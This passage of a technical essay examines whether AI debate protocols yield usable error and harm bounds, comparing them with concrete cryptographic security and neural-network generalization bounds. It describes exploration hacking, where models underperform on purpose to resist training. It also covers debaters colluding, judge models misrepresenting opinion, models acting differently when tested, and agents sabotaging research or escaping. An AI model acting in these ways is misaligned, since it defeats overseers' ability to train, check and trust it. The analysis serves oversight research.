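A newer protocol suggests that most of the 10²⁵ comes from how Bob is constructed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with the same ρ, but Bob no longer estimates anything. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob calculates the step's ρ from her answers, and she loses at once if it exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining subclaim.

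With the 90 drug studies, Bob picks one of the 60 that Alice says support the drug. If her conclusion is false, at least 15 of those 60 answers are false, so he picks a false one at least a quarter of the time. In every round, the chance of picking a false answer is at least 1/ρ, so over d rounds a false conclusion loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). This bound has no hidden constant and holds for each question, not just on average. An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins.

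Repeating the debate raises the chance of catching a lie. To catch 99% of false answers:

- Halving over 20 rounds takes about 4.8 million debates, which is still more than the million steps in the transcript.
- The two-of-five rule takes about 9,100 debates at 34 rounds.
- At nine rounds, the two-of-five rule takes only 32.

Each debate uses one human judgement, so these figures can't be compared directly with the model calls above. A rough comparison counts one model call for each subclaim Alice answers. She answers five per round, or 170 in a 34-round debate, so 9,100 debates take about 1.5 million calls, compared with 3.9·10²³ for prover-estimator debate. The guarantees also differ, since one is about the chance of catching a lie on a given question and the other is about the share of wrong answers after training.

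Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, every final subclaim asks a different question, and Bob and the judge can learn about human judgement only by querying it. Bob and the judge then need at least (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d queries in total to reach the right verdict with probability 1 − ε. At ε = 0.01 this is about 1.03 million queries for halving and 1,900 for 34 rounds of the two-of-five rule. Under these assumptions, even a tighter proof would not make halving save anything. Doubly-efficient debate can rely on one human judgement only because its debaters have already worked through the entire transcript.

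The new protocol still depends on a judge who makes no mistakes. If people misjudge 1% of the final subclaims at random, an honest Alice would lose about 91 of 9,100 debates and a dishonest one about 96, a difference well within normal variation. At nine rounds the problem is manageable, since an honest Alice would lose 0.3 of 32 debates on average and a dishonest one more than four. Asking several people would reduce random mistakes but not shared ones. The judge's error rate has to be small compared with ρ^(−d), which may limit the depth of a real debate well before the amount of computation does.

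### The error in the 2025 theorem

Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error in the main theorem of the 2025 preprint and joined the paper as authors. The July 2026 version replaces both the definition of stability and the proof.

The old definition required the main claim to have a smaller error than its subclaims. In their announcement, Brown-Cohen and Irving gave the example that if Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95% probability. This can work if the subclaims fail independently. But if there is a 10% chance that they all fail together, no rule for combining them can bring the error below 10%.

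The 2025 condition applied only when Bob's probability for each subclaim stayed close to the truth even after earlier subclaims had turned out false. It therefore didn't cover a Bob who says there is a 1% chance that all 60 favourable drug studies share the same flaw, because for him one flawed study makes the next certain to be flawed. The new definition uses only the overall probability of each subclaim and allows any correlation between them. As a result, ρ is at least 1 for any step whose answer depends on its subclaims, and errors can grow from one level to the next. The factor ρ^(2d+2) in the theorem accounts for this growth.

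Even if the old theorem had been correct, it would have said little about problems of ordinary size. It tied the number of rounds to the length of the question by

d = log n / log(8/ε) − 1.

For n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, this gives 0.03 rounds. A single round would need a question of 640,000 bits, and 20 rounds would need one of about 10⁶¹ bits. A reader could not tell this from the O-notation in the headline result.

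The error was public for about a year. The paper thanks seven people for detailed comments or discussion of its place in safety cases. Barnes, a critic of the approach, had praised the technical work. The paper also jokingly thanks Lean for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. Unlike the theorem on doubly-efficient debate, this one has no published proof that is fully machine-checked.

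A safety case written in 2025 could have cited the theorem in good faith for an error rate below 4ε, but that step of its argument would have been unsupported. The corrected guarantee of 5ε looks similar, but it depends on a different condition and has different resource requirements. An assessor who saw even a 1% chance of another serious mistake in the proof would have to include that chance in the risk estimate, where it would outweigh a one-in-a-million failure rate derived from the theorem.

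The October protocol offers some reassurance, because its proof is about a page long and reaches a similar conclusion from the same notion of stability. But it isn't an independent check, because Brown-Cohen wrote it with the three people who found the error. A complete formalization would settle whether the theorem follows from its definitions, and the newer proof looks like the easier one to start with because it is so short.

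## How have cryptography and learning theory turned such theorems into numbers?

Cryptographers write each theorem as an explicit limit on what an attacker can achieve with a given amount of computing, then combine it with measurements of the best known attacks. Learning theorists have proved error limits below 100% for some neural networks, but their limits for language models are still closer to random guessing than to the models' measured performance. A protocol from July 2026 applies cryptographic tools directly to human judgement. With about 1,400 judgements, it can keep the chance of accepting a false answer below one in a million, but only if people judge consistently and the answer would stay the same if a small share of their judgements were wrong.

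### Concrete security

An asymptotic security theorem typically rules out any polynomial-time attacker whose chance of success is more than negligible. A negligible chance shrinks faster than 1/kᶜ for every fixed c as the key length k grows. This doesn't give the probability that an attacker will break a 128-bit key, just as O(n²) doesn't give a running time.

Rogaway recalls in *Practice-Oriented Provable Security and the Social Construction of Cryptography* that cryptographers used to associate security proofs with asymptotic analysis and inefficient designs. In the 1990s he and Mihir Bellare developed an alternative, which Bellare's *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security* describes as a way to derive practical protocols from the ideas of provable security. In their theorems, an attacker who runs for time t and sees q messages succeeds with probability at most ε, where ε is an explicit function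 of t and q.

*A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) analysed common ways of encrypting long messages and found limits that match known attacks. In one of these methods, cipher block chaining, the sender cuts a message into blocks and mixes each one with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. If two encrypted blocks match, an eavesdropper learns something about the text. Among q blocks of n bits each, the probability of a match is about q²/2ⁿ⁺¹. For 34 gigabytes of traffic, the chance of a match is roughly 40% with 64-bit blocks and below one in 10²⁰ with 128-bit blocks.

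An engineer can use this formula to decide how often to change keys. It has most parts of a risk bound: an event, an exposure in gigabytes and a probability. But it assumes that the cipher itself has no exploitable weakness, which nobody has proved for any cipher in common use.

### What a loose reduction costs

Many security theorems are reductions. A reduction is a procedure that would turn any successful attack on a system into a solution to a problem that people believe is hard, such as factoring a large number. If factoring is hard, the attack must be hard too, though not necessarily as hard as factoring.

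Koblitz and Menezes (2019), in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, measure the difference with a tightness gap. Suppose an attacker takes time T and succeeds with probability ε, and the reduction uses this attacker to solve the hard problem in time T′ with probability ε′. The gap is

(T′ · ε) / (T · ε′).

Cryptographers call a reduction tight when the gap is close to 1, which means that breaking the system is about as hard as solving the problem. With a gap of 2⁴⁰, the theorem guarantees only that an attack takes at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times as much work as solving the problem.

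Suppose a signature scheme depends on factoring and its proof has a gap of 2⁴⁰. The American standards agency NIST treats factoring a 3,072-bit number as taking about 2¹²⁸ steps. At this key length, the theorem guarantees only that a forger needs 2⁸⁸ steps. To guarantee 2¹²⁸, the developer needs numbers that take 2¹⁶⁸ steps to factor. According to the running-time formula for the fastest known factoring method, these numbers would be about 5,600 bits long. Signing would then take roughly six times as long, since signing time grows with about the cube of the key length.

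Sometimes the gap corresponds to a real attack. Suppose n people each have a secret key for authenticating messages, and an attacker succeeds by finding any one of the keys. The natural reduction from one user to many has a gap of n, and Koblitz and Menezes describe an attack that is n times faster than the best generic attack on a single user. The attacker gets everyone to authenticate the same message, which yields n authentication tags, then guesses keys and compares the tag each guess produces with all n at once. With 128-bit keys and a million users, finding one key takes about 2¹⁰⁸ guesses instead of 2¹²⁸. Lengthening the keys to 148 bits restores the original security.

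### The dispute over tightness

Koblitz and Menezes, two mathematicians who have criticised the interpretation of security proofs since 2004, argue that cryptographers often ignore these gaps. Their clearest example is the Blum-Blum-Shub generator, which produces random-looking bits by repeatedly squaring a number and keeping the remainder after division by n. An asymptotic theorem allows the user to extract O(log log n) bits from each squaring. Some people took this to mean 9 bits per squaring when n is 768 bits long, because log₂ 768 is about 9.6.

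Koblitz and Menezes put these values into the best concrete theorems available. One guaranteed security only against an attacker whose running time was below a huge negative number, and the other only against an attacker whose running time was below 2 to a large negative power. Neither rules out any real attacker. The asymptotic theorem was correct, but the number 9 didn't follow from it.

A dispute over HMAC, a widely used method for authenticating messages, concerned the kind of attacker a theorem covers. In 2006, Bellare published a proof for NMAC, a close relative of HMAC. He combined the proof with the fastest generic attack he considered on one of NMAC's components, and concluded that NMAC with the hash function SHA-1 was secure for up to about 2⁶⁰ queries, for messages of up to about a million blocks.

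In 2012, Koblitz and Menezes objected that Bellare's reduction used a pair of messages that exists mathematically but that nobody could feasibly find. To use the theorem, Bellare therefore had to assume that the component could also resist attackers who had such information, and these attackers do much better. Under this assumption, they calculated that the guarantee covers at most 2³⁰ queries. At a million queries a second, an attacker would reach 2³⁰ in 18 minutes and 2⁶⁰ in about 36,000 years.

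Bellare replied that concrete security had always allowed attackers this kind of help, and that he had expected readers to know this. In lecture notes, he and Shafi Goldwasser had argued that a theorem is better if it covers stronger attackers. Koblitz and Menezes answer that the theorem's assumption then has to hold against stronger attackers too. Nobody can easily test such an assumption, since real attackers don't have unfindable information.

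This account comes from one side of the dispute, but the critics seem right that the figure of 2⁶⁰ didn't follow from the theorem. The lower figure of 2³⁰ queries is only what the proof guarantees. NMAC may be far stronger, so the figure doesn't mean that anyone can break it with that many queries.

A large gap may also disappear when someone finds a better proof. The designers of the signature scheme XMSS-T published a tight proof, but Chris Peikert noticed that it relied on a property that a random function almost certainly lacks. Repairing the proof could increase the gap by a factor of around 2⁶⁰. By the time he noticed, the same mistake had spread to the security theorem for SPHINCS+, which was competing to become an American standard. In 2022, Andreas Hülsing, one of the designers of XMSS-T, and Mikhail Kudinov published a new tight proof for SPHINCS+.

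Koblitz and Menezes warn against choosing a system only because its security proof is tight. In one case, a tight proof is known when all users share the same elliptic curve, the mathematical structure behind their keys, but not when each user has a different one. It would be strange if sharing a curve made the keys safer.

### Decades of measured attacks

According to Koblitz and Menezes, standards bodies generally don't allow for tightness gaps when they recommend key lengths. These bodies rely heavily on how much computation the best known attacks require. A theorem connects a system's security to the hardness of a problem, but people have to measure how hard the problem is by trying to solve it.

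In 1977, Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, volunteers factored a 129-digit number, helped by faster computers and much better methods. In 2020, a team factored a 250-digit (829-bit) number using about 2,700 years of processor-core time. The standard running-time formula implies that factoring a 3,072-bit number would take about 10¹⁸ times as much work as the 829-bit one.

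That extrapolation assumes that nobody finds a much better method, and a large quantum computer would invalidate it. It is still far better evidence than cryptographers have for a new problem. For example, the designers of the cipher QUAD supported it with a non-tight proof based on the difficulty of solving systems of quadratic equations. Other researchers then examined three of its proposed settings. They broke the cipher in one, solved the underlying equations in another, and showed that the proof guaranteed nothing in the third.

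Attackers can also exploit a difference between the real system and the one the theorem describes. In 2009, Yehuda Lindell proved that a Bluetooth method for agreeing on a secret key was secure. His proof treated each exchanged value as a single object, but real devices sent two coordinates and authenticated only one. In 2018, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann showed that an intruder could replace the other coordinate with zero. In a quarter of attempts, both devices agreed on a key of zero, which the intruder knew.

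### Bounds on the errors of neural networks

Learning theorists study how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose training could have produced any of N different models, and the m training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones. A standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, is

error on new examples ≤ error in training + √((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

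For a network with a million parameters of 32 bits each, ln N is about 22 million. With 60,000 training examples, the added term is about 13.6, so the theorem gives an upper bound of roughly 1,360% on the error rate. Theorists call a bound vacuous when it adds nothing to what was already known, such as an error bound above 100%.

Compressing the trained network can tighten the bound. If the researcher fixes a compression method in advance, the penalty depends on the length of the compressed file instead of the number of parameters. In this example, a file of at most 43,000 bits keeps the penalty to 50 percentage points. That is about 1/740 of the network's original size, so the method helps only if training has produced a network simple enough to compress heavily.

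The PAC-Bayes method measures simplicity differently. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a probability distribution, called the prior, over possible network weights. After training, the researcher adds random noise to the trained weights, which gives a second distribution. The penalty grows with the distance between this distribution and the prior. If the network still works with a lot of noise in its weights, the two distributions can overlap more and the penalty is smaller.

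In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used this method to get a non-vacuous bound for a three-layer network that recognised handwritten digits. They adjusted the second distribution to make the bound as small as possible. For one network, the bound on the error rate was about 16%, while the error rate on fresh examples was about 3%. However, the bound applied to a network that draws new random weights for every prediction, and people rarely use networks that way.

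Later bounds for language models have a similar limitation. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) points out that a 2024 bound for Meta's LLaMA2 applies to a copy compressed to 2 bits per parameter. The original model may have a different error rate.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bounds the average loss of two small language models in bits per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A loss of b bits per token corresponds to a perplexity of 2ᵇ.

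| Model | Random guessing | Measured loss | Bound with 32,000 calibration samples | Bound with 200,000 calibration samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 15.62 | 7.37 | 20.11 | 14.84 |
| Gemma-2B | 17.97 | 6.43 | 15.42 | 13.60 |

With enough calibration data, both bounds are better than random guessing. For Gemma-2B, the bound is equivalent to choosing evenly among about 12,000 tokens, while the model's measured performance is equivalent to choosing among 86. For GPT-2 Small, the figures are about 29,000 and 165. These bounds are a theoretical achievement, but a developer would learn very little from them about how the models behave.

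Bounds can be more useful when training changes only a small part of a system. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) studies bounds for choosing a model's prompt while leaving the model unchanged. If a prompt has 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are so many possible prompts that the added term is 104 percentage points for 100 examples. A prior that favours natural language can reduce this term. If the chosen prompt takes 3 bits per token under that prior, the term falls to about 46 points, before a small allowance for δ.

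*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training that rewards a model for answers that can be checked, which is closer to debate. But in debate the reward comes from a judge who may be wrong, so a bound on the model's future rewards would not directly limit its false answers.

The error rates that matter for safety are also much smaller. If a model makes no mistakes in training, the bound improves to (ln N + ln(1/δ))/m. For a model with 2 billion parameters, compressed to 2 bits each, guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million would take about 2.8·10¹⁵ correctly labelled examples. A developer can usually get a tighter figure by testing the model on examples kept out of training.

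These bounds also assume that future examples resemble the training examples. If an opponent chooses the questions, or a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the bounds no longer apply.

### One prover and a human judge

Cryptographic protocols can limit the chance of accepting a false claim even when a dishonest prover chooses the claim. Chen and colleagues try to keep this advantage while using human judgement and only one AI system.

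Barbara, Chiesa and Guan prove in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024) that this can't work for every computation. They use a random oracle, which gives a random answer to each new question and repeats that answer if asked again. For every running time t, some computation requires the judge to ask the oracle a number of questions at least proportional to t, even if the prover has limited computing power and answers follow-up questions.

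The theorem is asymptotic, so it does not rule out a constant-factor saving for the judge. It also concerns random answers, while human judgements have patterns that a protocol might exploit. Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by assuming that the computation is ε-robust. To get a false result, a prover must then falsify more than a fraction ε of the judgements, so random checks have a good chance of finding a lie.

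Their simplest protocol works as follows:

1. The prover carries out the computation and records every question together with its predicted human answer.
2. The prover sends the judge a short digital fingerprint of the record. It can't feasibly change an entry later without the judge noticing.
3. The prover shows, by a standard cryptographic method, that the recorded answers lead to the claimed result.
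4. The judge picks entries at random, asks people those questions and rejects the claim if any answer differs from the record.

The theorem gives the number of human judgements as O(1/ε), but the protocol uses 2/ε, which is 200 judgements at ε = 1%. If more than 1% of the record is false, the chance that all 200 judgements miss the false entries is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. With 1,380 judgements, which would take under four hours at ten seconds each, this chance falls to less than one in a million. The protocol also assumes that a cheating prover cannot break the cryptography, which adds a further, supposedly tiny, chance of failure.

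Chen and colleagues have other protocols that work even if the cheating prover has unlimited computing power. In these, the judge chooses a parameter σ, and the chance of accepting a false claim is at most 2^(−σ), which is slightly less than one in a million when σ = 20. The last column of the table sets ε to 1% and the hidden constants to 1, except in the third row, which uses the protocol's own constant.

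| Setting | Cheating prover's computing power | Chance of accepting a false claim | Human judgements | With σ = 20 and ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust; all questions fixed in advance | Unlimited | 2^(−σ) | O(σ/ε) | About 2,000 |
| Robust; d levels of questions, each depending on earlier answers | Unlimited | 2^(−σ) | O((σ + log d) · d · log d / ε) | About 77,000 for d = 10 |
| Robust; any order of questions | Polynomial time | At most 1/2 per run | O(1/ε) | 200 per run |
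| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | Polynomial time | Negligible | 1 | 1 |

The error probability is an input here. Reducing it from one in a million to one in a trillion means doubling σ from 20 to 40, which only doubles the number of judgements in the first row. In prover-estimator debate, the same reduction would multiply the proven bound on computation by a trillion.

The summary of results in Chen and colleagues' paper omits logarithmic factors. For ten levels of questions, it gives the order σd/ε, or 20,000 judgements. Including the logarithms raises this to 77,000. In the first row, the number of judgements has no omitted logarithm, but the machine's running time and the number of messages include an unspecified power of log S, where S is the size of the computation. If S is a million, log₂ S is about 20. Its square is 400 and its fifth power is 3.2 million, so the running time and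 number of messages are hard to estimate without knowing the power.

The protocols work best when the evidence is far from the point where the answer would change. Suppose a review depends on whether most of 9,000 judgements favour a drug, and only 3,000 do. To claim that most favour it, the prover has to give at least 1,501 false answers, or about one in six. The probability that 77 random checks would miss all of them is below one in a million.

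A contract that passes only if people approve all 1,000 clauses is much harder, and taking a majority vote on each clause doesn't make it robust. If 101 people judge each clause, a prover can reverse the result by changing 51 answers about one clause, which is about 0.05% of the 101,000 answers. Asking more people about every clause barely changes that percentage. With σ = 20, σ/ε is then about 40,000 judgements, while asking one person about each clause takes only 1,000.

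Inconsistent human judgement is another difficulty. Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is a natural assumption because people make mistakes, but their protocol rejects a claim after a single mismatch. If people randomly disagree with an honest record on 1% of questions, the chance that all 1,380 checks match is about one in a million, so the judge would almost always reject the honest prover.

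Allowing a few mismatches could help if people make far fewer mistakes than the prover needs to make. With a human error rate of one in 1,000, the judge could make 4,500 checks and allow up to 18 mismatches. The chance of rejecting an honest record and the chance of accepting one with 1% false answers would both be below one in a million. However, the published proof doesn't cover this version, and it wouldn't correct mistakes that most people share.

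The last row of the table looks best, but it requires the oracle to behave like a simple polynomial and to answer questions that are not ordinary text. Although a database can be converted into this form, nobody knows how to convert a lawyer's judgement.

Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, suggest another way around the impossibility result. A person or laboratory digitally signs each answer, so the judge can check that the prover reported it correctly without asking again. This needs neither a second debater nor a robust computation, but the judge has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers. When the oracle is a person, signing also doesn't reduce the human work, because that person has to answer every question in the computation. In debate and in Chen and colleagues' protocols, the AI system predicts most of those answers.

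Chen and colleagues call for experiments to find out which realistic tasks are robust enough and whether the protocols are practical. They also note that the judge needs a description of the computation, so their methods don't yet cover tasks people don't know how to do.

### What carries over to debate

Debate theorists can adopt the concrete style of cryptography without new science by publishing explicit constants, reporting how much a reduction loses, and stating which resources each party has. The theorems would then be easier to compare, and readers could see at once when a guarantee is vacuous for problems of ordinary size.

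Debate has losses that resemble a tightness gap. In prover-estimator debate with 20 rounds of halving, training must come within ε/2²¹ of equilibrium to guarantee an error rate below 5ε, where ε is now the theorem's error parameter. A cryptographer can compensate for a gap of 2²¹ by adding 21 bits to a secret key, or by using an RSA key of about 4,300 bits instead of 3,072. An AI developer can't similarly choose how close training comes to equilibrium. More training may help, but nobody has shown how much is enough.

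The HMAC dispute is also relevant, because to show that a suitable Bob exists, the proof of the prover-estimator theorem uses a procedure that requires true answers nobody has. The theorem makes an assumption about the best possible Bob, and a developer who measures only the Bobs that training can find hasn't tested that assumption. Similarly, studying known attacks on a hash function didn't test the assumption behind Bellare's theorem.

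Cryptography and debate differ most in the evidence for their assumptions. Anyone can try to factor a published number, and a successful attempt is easy to verify. A similar record for debate would show how often people or AI systems could make trained debaters win with false answers as the attackers used more computing power. It would also need questions with known answers that were hard enough to resemble the intended use. No such record exists on a scale comparable to decades of attacks on ciphers. Even if researchers started one now, each new training run could produce a debater with different weaknesses, whereas a new 3,072-bit number is about as hard to factor as earlier ones.

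## How does an error rate in training become a probability of harm?

A developer can convert an error rate into a probability of harm only if they know how many errors the harm requires and whether errors tend to happen together. Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, 1% of its actions are bad on average, and sabotaging the research takes 150 bad actions. If the errors are independent, the probability of sabotage is below about 1 in 50,000 per run. If the agent can concentrate its errors in some runs, the probability could be as high as two in three. The debate theorems limit only the average error rate, so they are compatible with both figures.

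Buhl and colleagues try to connect the error rate in training to the probability of harm for an agent that does AI research in an offline data centre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The agent could do harm by writing false research, hiding malicious code in its output or escaping. Buhl and colleagues work through only the first of these.

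In UK AISI's summary of the argument, an accurate reward and evidence that the model has explored its options together give an error rate, and continued training maintains that rate after deployment. In the table, ε′ is the error rate at the end of training and ε is the slightly higher rate that the developer allows in deployment.

| Claim | Theorem | What developers can measure | What is missing |
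|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium | Suitable debaters of limited size exist | Whether rewards have stopped rising | Evidence that no better strategy remains untried |
| 2. At equilibrium, at most a fraction ε′ of answers is wrong | A limit on errors, for stable arguments whose subclaims the model can answer | Judges' accuracy on questions with known answers | Judges' shared mistakes on all other questions |
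| 3. In deployment, the rate stays below ε | A limit on total loss, for simple models and a perfect reward | The delay before retraining | A similar result for neural networks |
| 4. A rate of ε cannot cause unacceptable harm | Standard inequalities from probability theory | The number of actions per run | The number of bad actions that harm requires, and whether errors are independent |

### Has training reached an equilibrium?

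Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the sketch, presents this approach as a compromise between testing alone and full verification. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), he proposes proving that debaters are honest at equilibrium and then collecting evidence that training reached that equilibrium.

Flat reward curves are weak evidence that training has reached an equilibrium, because rewards also stop rising when training gets stuck. The Go program KataGo, which like debate trains by self-play, plays far better than any human but was still a long way from equilibrium. By 2023, researchers had trained an opponent that beat it in more than 90% of games, even though amateurs could beat that opponent.

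Research on large games gives a rough idea of how long training could take. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) studies two players who repeatedly choose among N actions. If an action is an answer of n bits, N is 2ⁿ. A player's regret is how much more the player would have earned by choosing the best single action in every round. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behaviour approaches an equilibrium as their average regret falls to zero.

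One known algorithm adds random noise to each action's past record and plays whichever action then looks best. Its total regret after T rounds is O(√(T ln N)), so its average regret is about √(ln N / T). Getting within α of equilibrium therefore takes about

T = ln N / α²

rounds, with the hidden constant set to 1. For answers of 1,000 bits, ln N is 693.

| Required closeness α | Rounds of play |
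|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 million |
| 0.001 (prover-estimator debate, two of five, 9 rounds) | 600 million |
| 4.8·10⁻⁹ (prover-estimator debate, halving, 20 rounds) | 3·10¹⁹ |

The prover-estimator theorem requires the last two values of α to guarantee an error rate below 5%. At a million debates a second, 3·10¹⁹ rounds would take about a million years.

The logarithm makes these figures much smaller than they could be otherwise, but it depends on an oracle that finds, in one step, the best noisy action against everything the opponent has done so far. For debate, that could mean training a new debater in every round, which is the difficult part. Without the noise, an efficient algorithm can have regret of order √N, or about 10¹⁵⁰ for 1,000-bit answers.

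N is also too small here because it counts answers to a single question. The sketch needs an equilibrium between policies, which determine a model's behaviour on every question. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings, so ln N is about 11 billion. Reaching even α = 0.01 would then take about 10¹⁴ rounds. The result also applies to the average of all the strategies played during training, while developers usually deploy the final model.

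These are upper limits, and neural networks may learn much faster because they apply what they learn on one question to others. But the numbers help explain why Buhl and colleagues worry about "bad constants or exponents". In the halving estimate, each extra level of the argument tree quadruples the number of rounds, so a tree ten levels deeper needs about a million times as many rounds.

### Exploration hacking

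Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking the main way training could stop short of equilibrium, though they admit this is mostly a hunch. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour the model tries. In one common method, the model answers the same question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If every answer gets the same score, training has nothing to reinforce. A model could therefore protect a false claim by never trying the counterargument that would defeat it. In debate, Alice and Bob may be copies of one model, so Bob might avoid the objections that Alice needs him to avoid.

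Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested in *Exploration Hacking* whether language models can resist training in this way. They taught mid-sized models to underperform on certain tasks, and some kept underperforming when reinforcement learning rewarded them for doing well. Current frontier models rarely reasoned about resisting when told only that they were in training, but some did when given detailed information about it.

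The results on detection are encouraging. Other models could spot the behaviour from the outputs, and small random changes to a model's weights partly restored its performance. However, Jang and colleagues note that their models reasoned openly about underperforming, and that the study covered only one model family and one training algorithm. A model that learned to underperform by itself might hide it better.

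Training on examples of good answers quickly restored the suppressed abilities. This remedy would be harder to use with debate, which developers want for questions they can't write good answers to themselves. Jang and colleagues suggest using examples from weaker trusted models or easier tasks, but have not tested this for the cases that matter most.

Buhl and colleagues call for "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob. If Bob learns to take another 0.02 from her average reward, training was at least 0.02 away from equilibrium. If he doesn't improve, that is weaker evidence that training was near equilibrium, since he may be holding back too. A Bob built from a different model would be less likely to cooperate with Alice, but he might lack her knowledge, which the theorem requires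 him to have.

The same problem affects another possible measurement, Alice's average reward, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues say developers can use to tell whether training has succeeded. Their limit on a dishonest Alice's reward assumes that Bob replies nearly as well as he can. If Bob holds back, she could earn a high reward with wrong answers.

### From equilibrium to wrong answers

The prover-estimator theorem converts a shortfall in training into wrong answers. If training is α away from equilibrium, the limit on the share of wrong answers rises by

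2 · α · ρ^(d+1),

where ρ is the stability parameter and d the number of rounds. For nine rounds of the two-of-five rule, ρ^(d+1) is about 9.3. If the frozen-Alice test found a shortfall of 0.02, the theorem could therefore guarantee nothing better than 37% wrong answers. For 20 rounds of halving, a shortfall of only 2.4·10⁻⁷ brings the limit to 100%.

An answer counts as "wrong" here if it differs from the output of a computation that Buhl and colleagues call M, which expands every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge assess every branch. M is too large to run, so debate is used to approximate it. The theorem only covers how well debate approximates M, so the developer must also argue that M's own conclusions are true.

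Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination, so a debater could use a word in different senses in different subclaims, as in the iceberg example. Each judge would see only one subclaim and find nothing wrong with it.

Judges can also be wrong, and stability helps to bound the effect. If each final subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being misjudged, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρᵈ · 1%, even if the mistakes are correlated. This bound is about 7.5% for nine rounds of the two-of-five rule. For halving over 20 rounds, the bound stays below 100% only if judges make fewer than about one mistake per million judgements.

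The model that imitates human judges in large-scale training adds its own errors to theirs. Buhl and colleagues also consider the possibility that this model deliberately misrepresents human opinion, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Developers can compare judgements with known answers in fields such as mathematics, but it is doubtful that the resulting error rate would apply to questions such as which research direction is most promising.

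### Keeping the error rate low in deployment

The theorem limits the average error rate over the training questions, but the mix of questions can change after deployment. Suppose a model always gets one type of question wrong. If that type makes up 0.1% of training, it adds 0.1 percentage points to the error rate. If it makes up 20% of the work after deployment, it adds 20 points. A model that recognised deployment and deliberately changed its behaviour could also have a higher error rate than it had in training.

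Buhl and colleagues respond by continuing training indefinitely. Debaters assess every action the agent takes, and the developer retrains the agent at regular intervals. This works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions matter little, so the developer can correct the model before serious harm builds up. They take the idea of a low-stakes setting from *Low Stakes Alignment* (Christiano, 2021).

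Christiano expresses this as a limit on regret, the difference in value between an aligned model's decisions and the actual model's. Let L be the most value a single decision can lose if every later decision is good. He imagines replacing the aligned model's decisions with the actual model's, one at a time. Each replacement loses at most L, and the losses add up to the total regret.

Optimisation theory can limit the sum when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that training has no false valleys to get stuck in. If D is the distance from the starting model to the best one and G is the steepest slope, gradient descent with step size s has regret of at most

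D²/(2s) + s·G²·T/2

after T decisions. Small steps make the first term large because the model learns slowly. Large steps make the second term large because the model overreacts to each decision. The best choice, s = D/(G√T), gives DG√T.

With a delay of k decisions before retraining, Christiano's target is a regret of O(Lk√T). He acknowledges that nobody can easily prove this for neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, though he thinks it is a reasonable expectation. He also assumes a perfect objective. Debate would provide an imperfect one, so Buhl and colleagues suggest a limit of

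O(Lk√T + Lε′T).

They propose this as a claim that a future safety case could make, but do not prove it. The table uses k = 100 and ε′ = 0.01, sets the hidden constant to 1, and gives losses as multiples of L.

| Decisions T | From slow learning, k√T | From wrong rewards, ε′T | Total per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1.01 |
| 1 million | 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.11 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 1 million | 0.02 |
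| 10 billion | 10 million | 100 million | 0.011 |

The second term is larger than the first when T exceeds (k/ε′)², which is 10⁸. At 10,000 decisions the limit is useless, since the loss from a single decision can't exceed L anyway. Beyond 10⁸ decisions, running for longer hardly reduces the limit on the loss per decision, which never falls below Lε′.

An agent that takes 10,000 actions in 12 hours acts about every four seconds, so retraining every 100 actions (k = 100) means retraining about every seven minutes. One data centre would need 10,000 such runs, or almost 14 years, to reach 10⁸ decisions. Until then, the developer would improve this limit more by retraining sooner than by making debate more accurate.

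The first term may be larger than it needs to be. In the convex case, a developer could rotate between k separate learners, each with its own feedback. This reduces the term from Lk√T to L√(kT) and moves the crossover to a million decisions. Training a large model this way would be wasteful, but the example shows that the crossover depends on the proof as well as on the agent.

A limit on total loss also doesn't control when the losses occur. At 10⁸ decisions, the table's limit is 2 million times L, which would permit 200 consecutive runs in which every action was as bad as possible. The sabotage calculation assumes that the error rate holds in each run, which a limit on total loss doesn't guarantee. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes more broadly that oversight methods mostly have empirical rather than formal support, and focus on single answers instead of sequences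 of actions.

### How likely are 150 bad actions?

Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does the maximum possible damage, because they can't tell which errors the reward would miss. If an agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of ε = 0.01, the expected number of errors is 100. If threat modelling suggests that successful sabotage takes 150 errors, the developer has to show that the agent is unlikely to make that many in one run.

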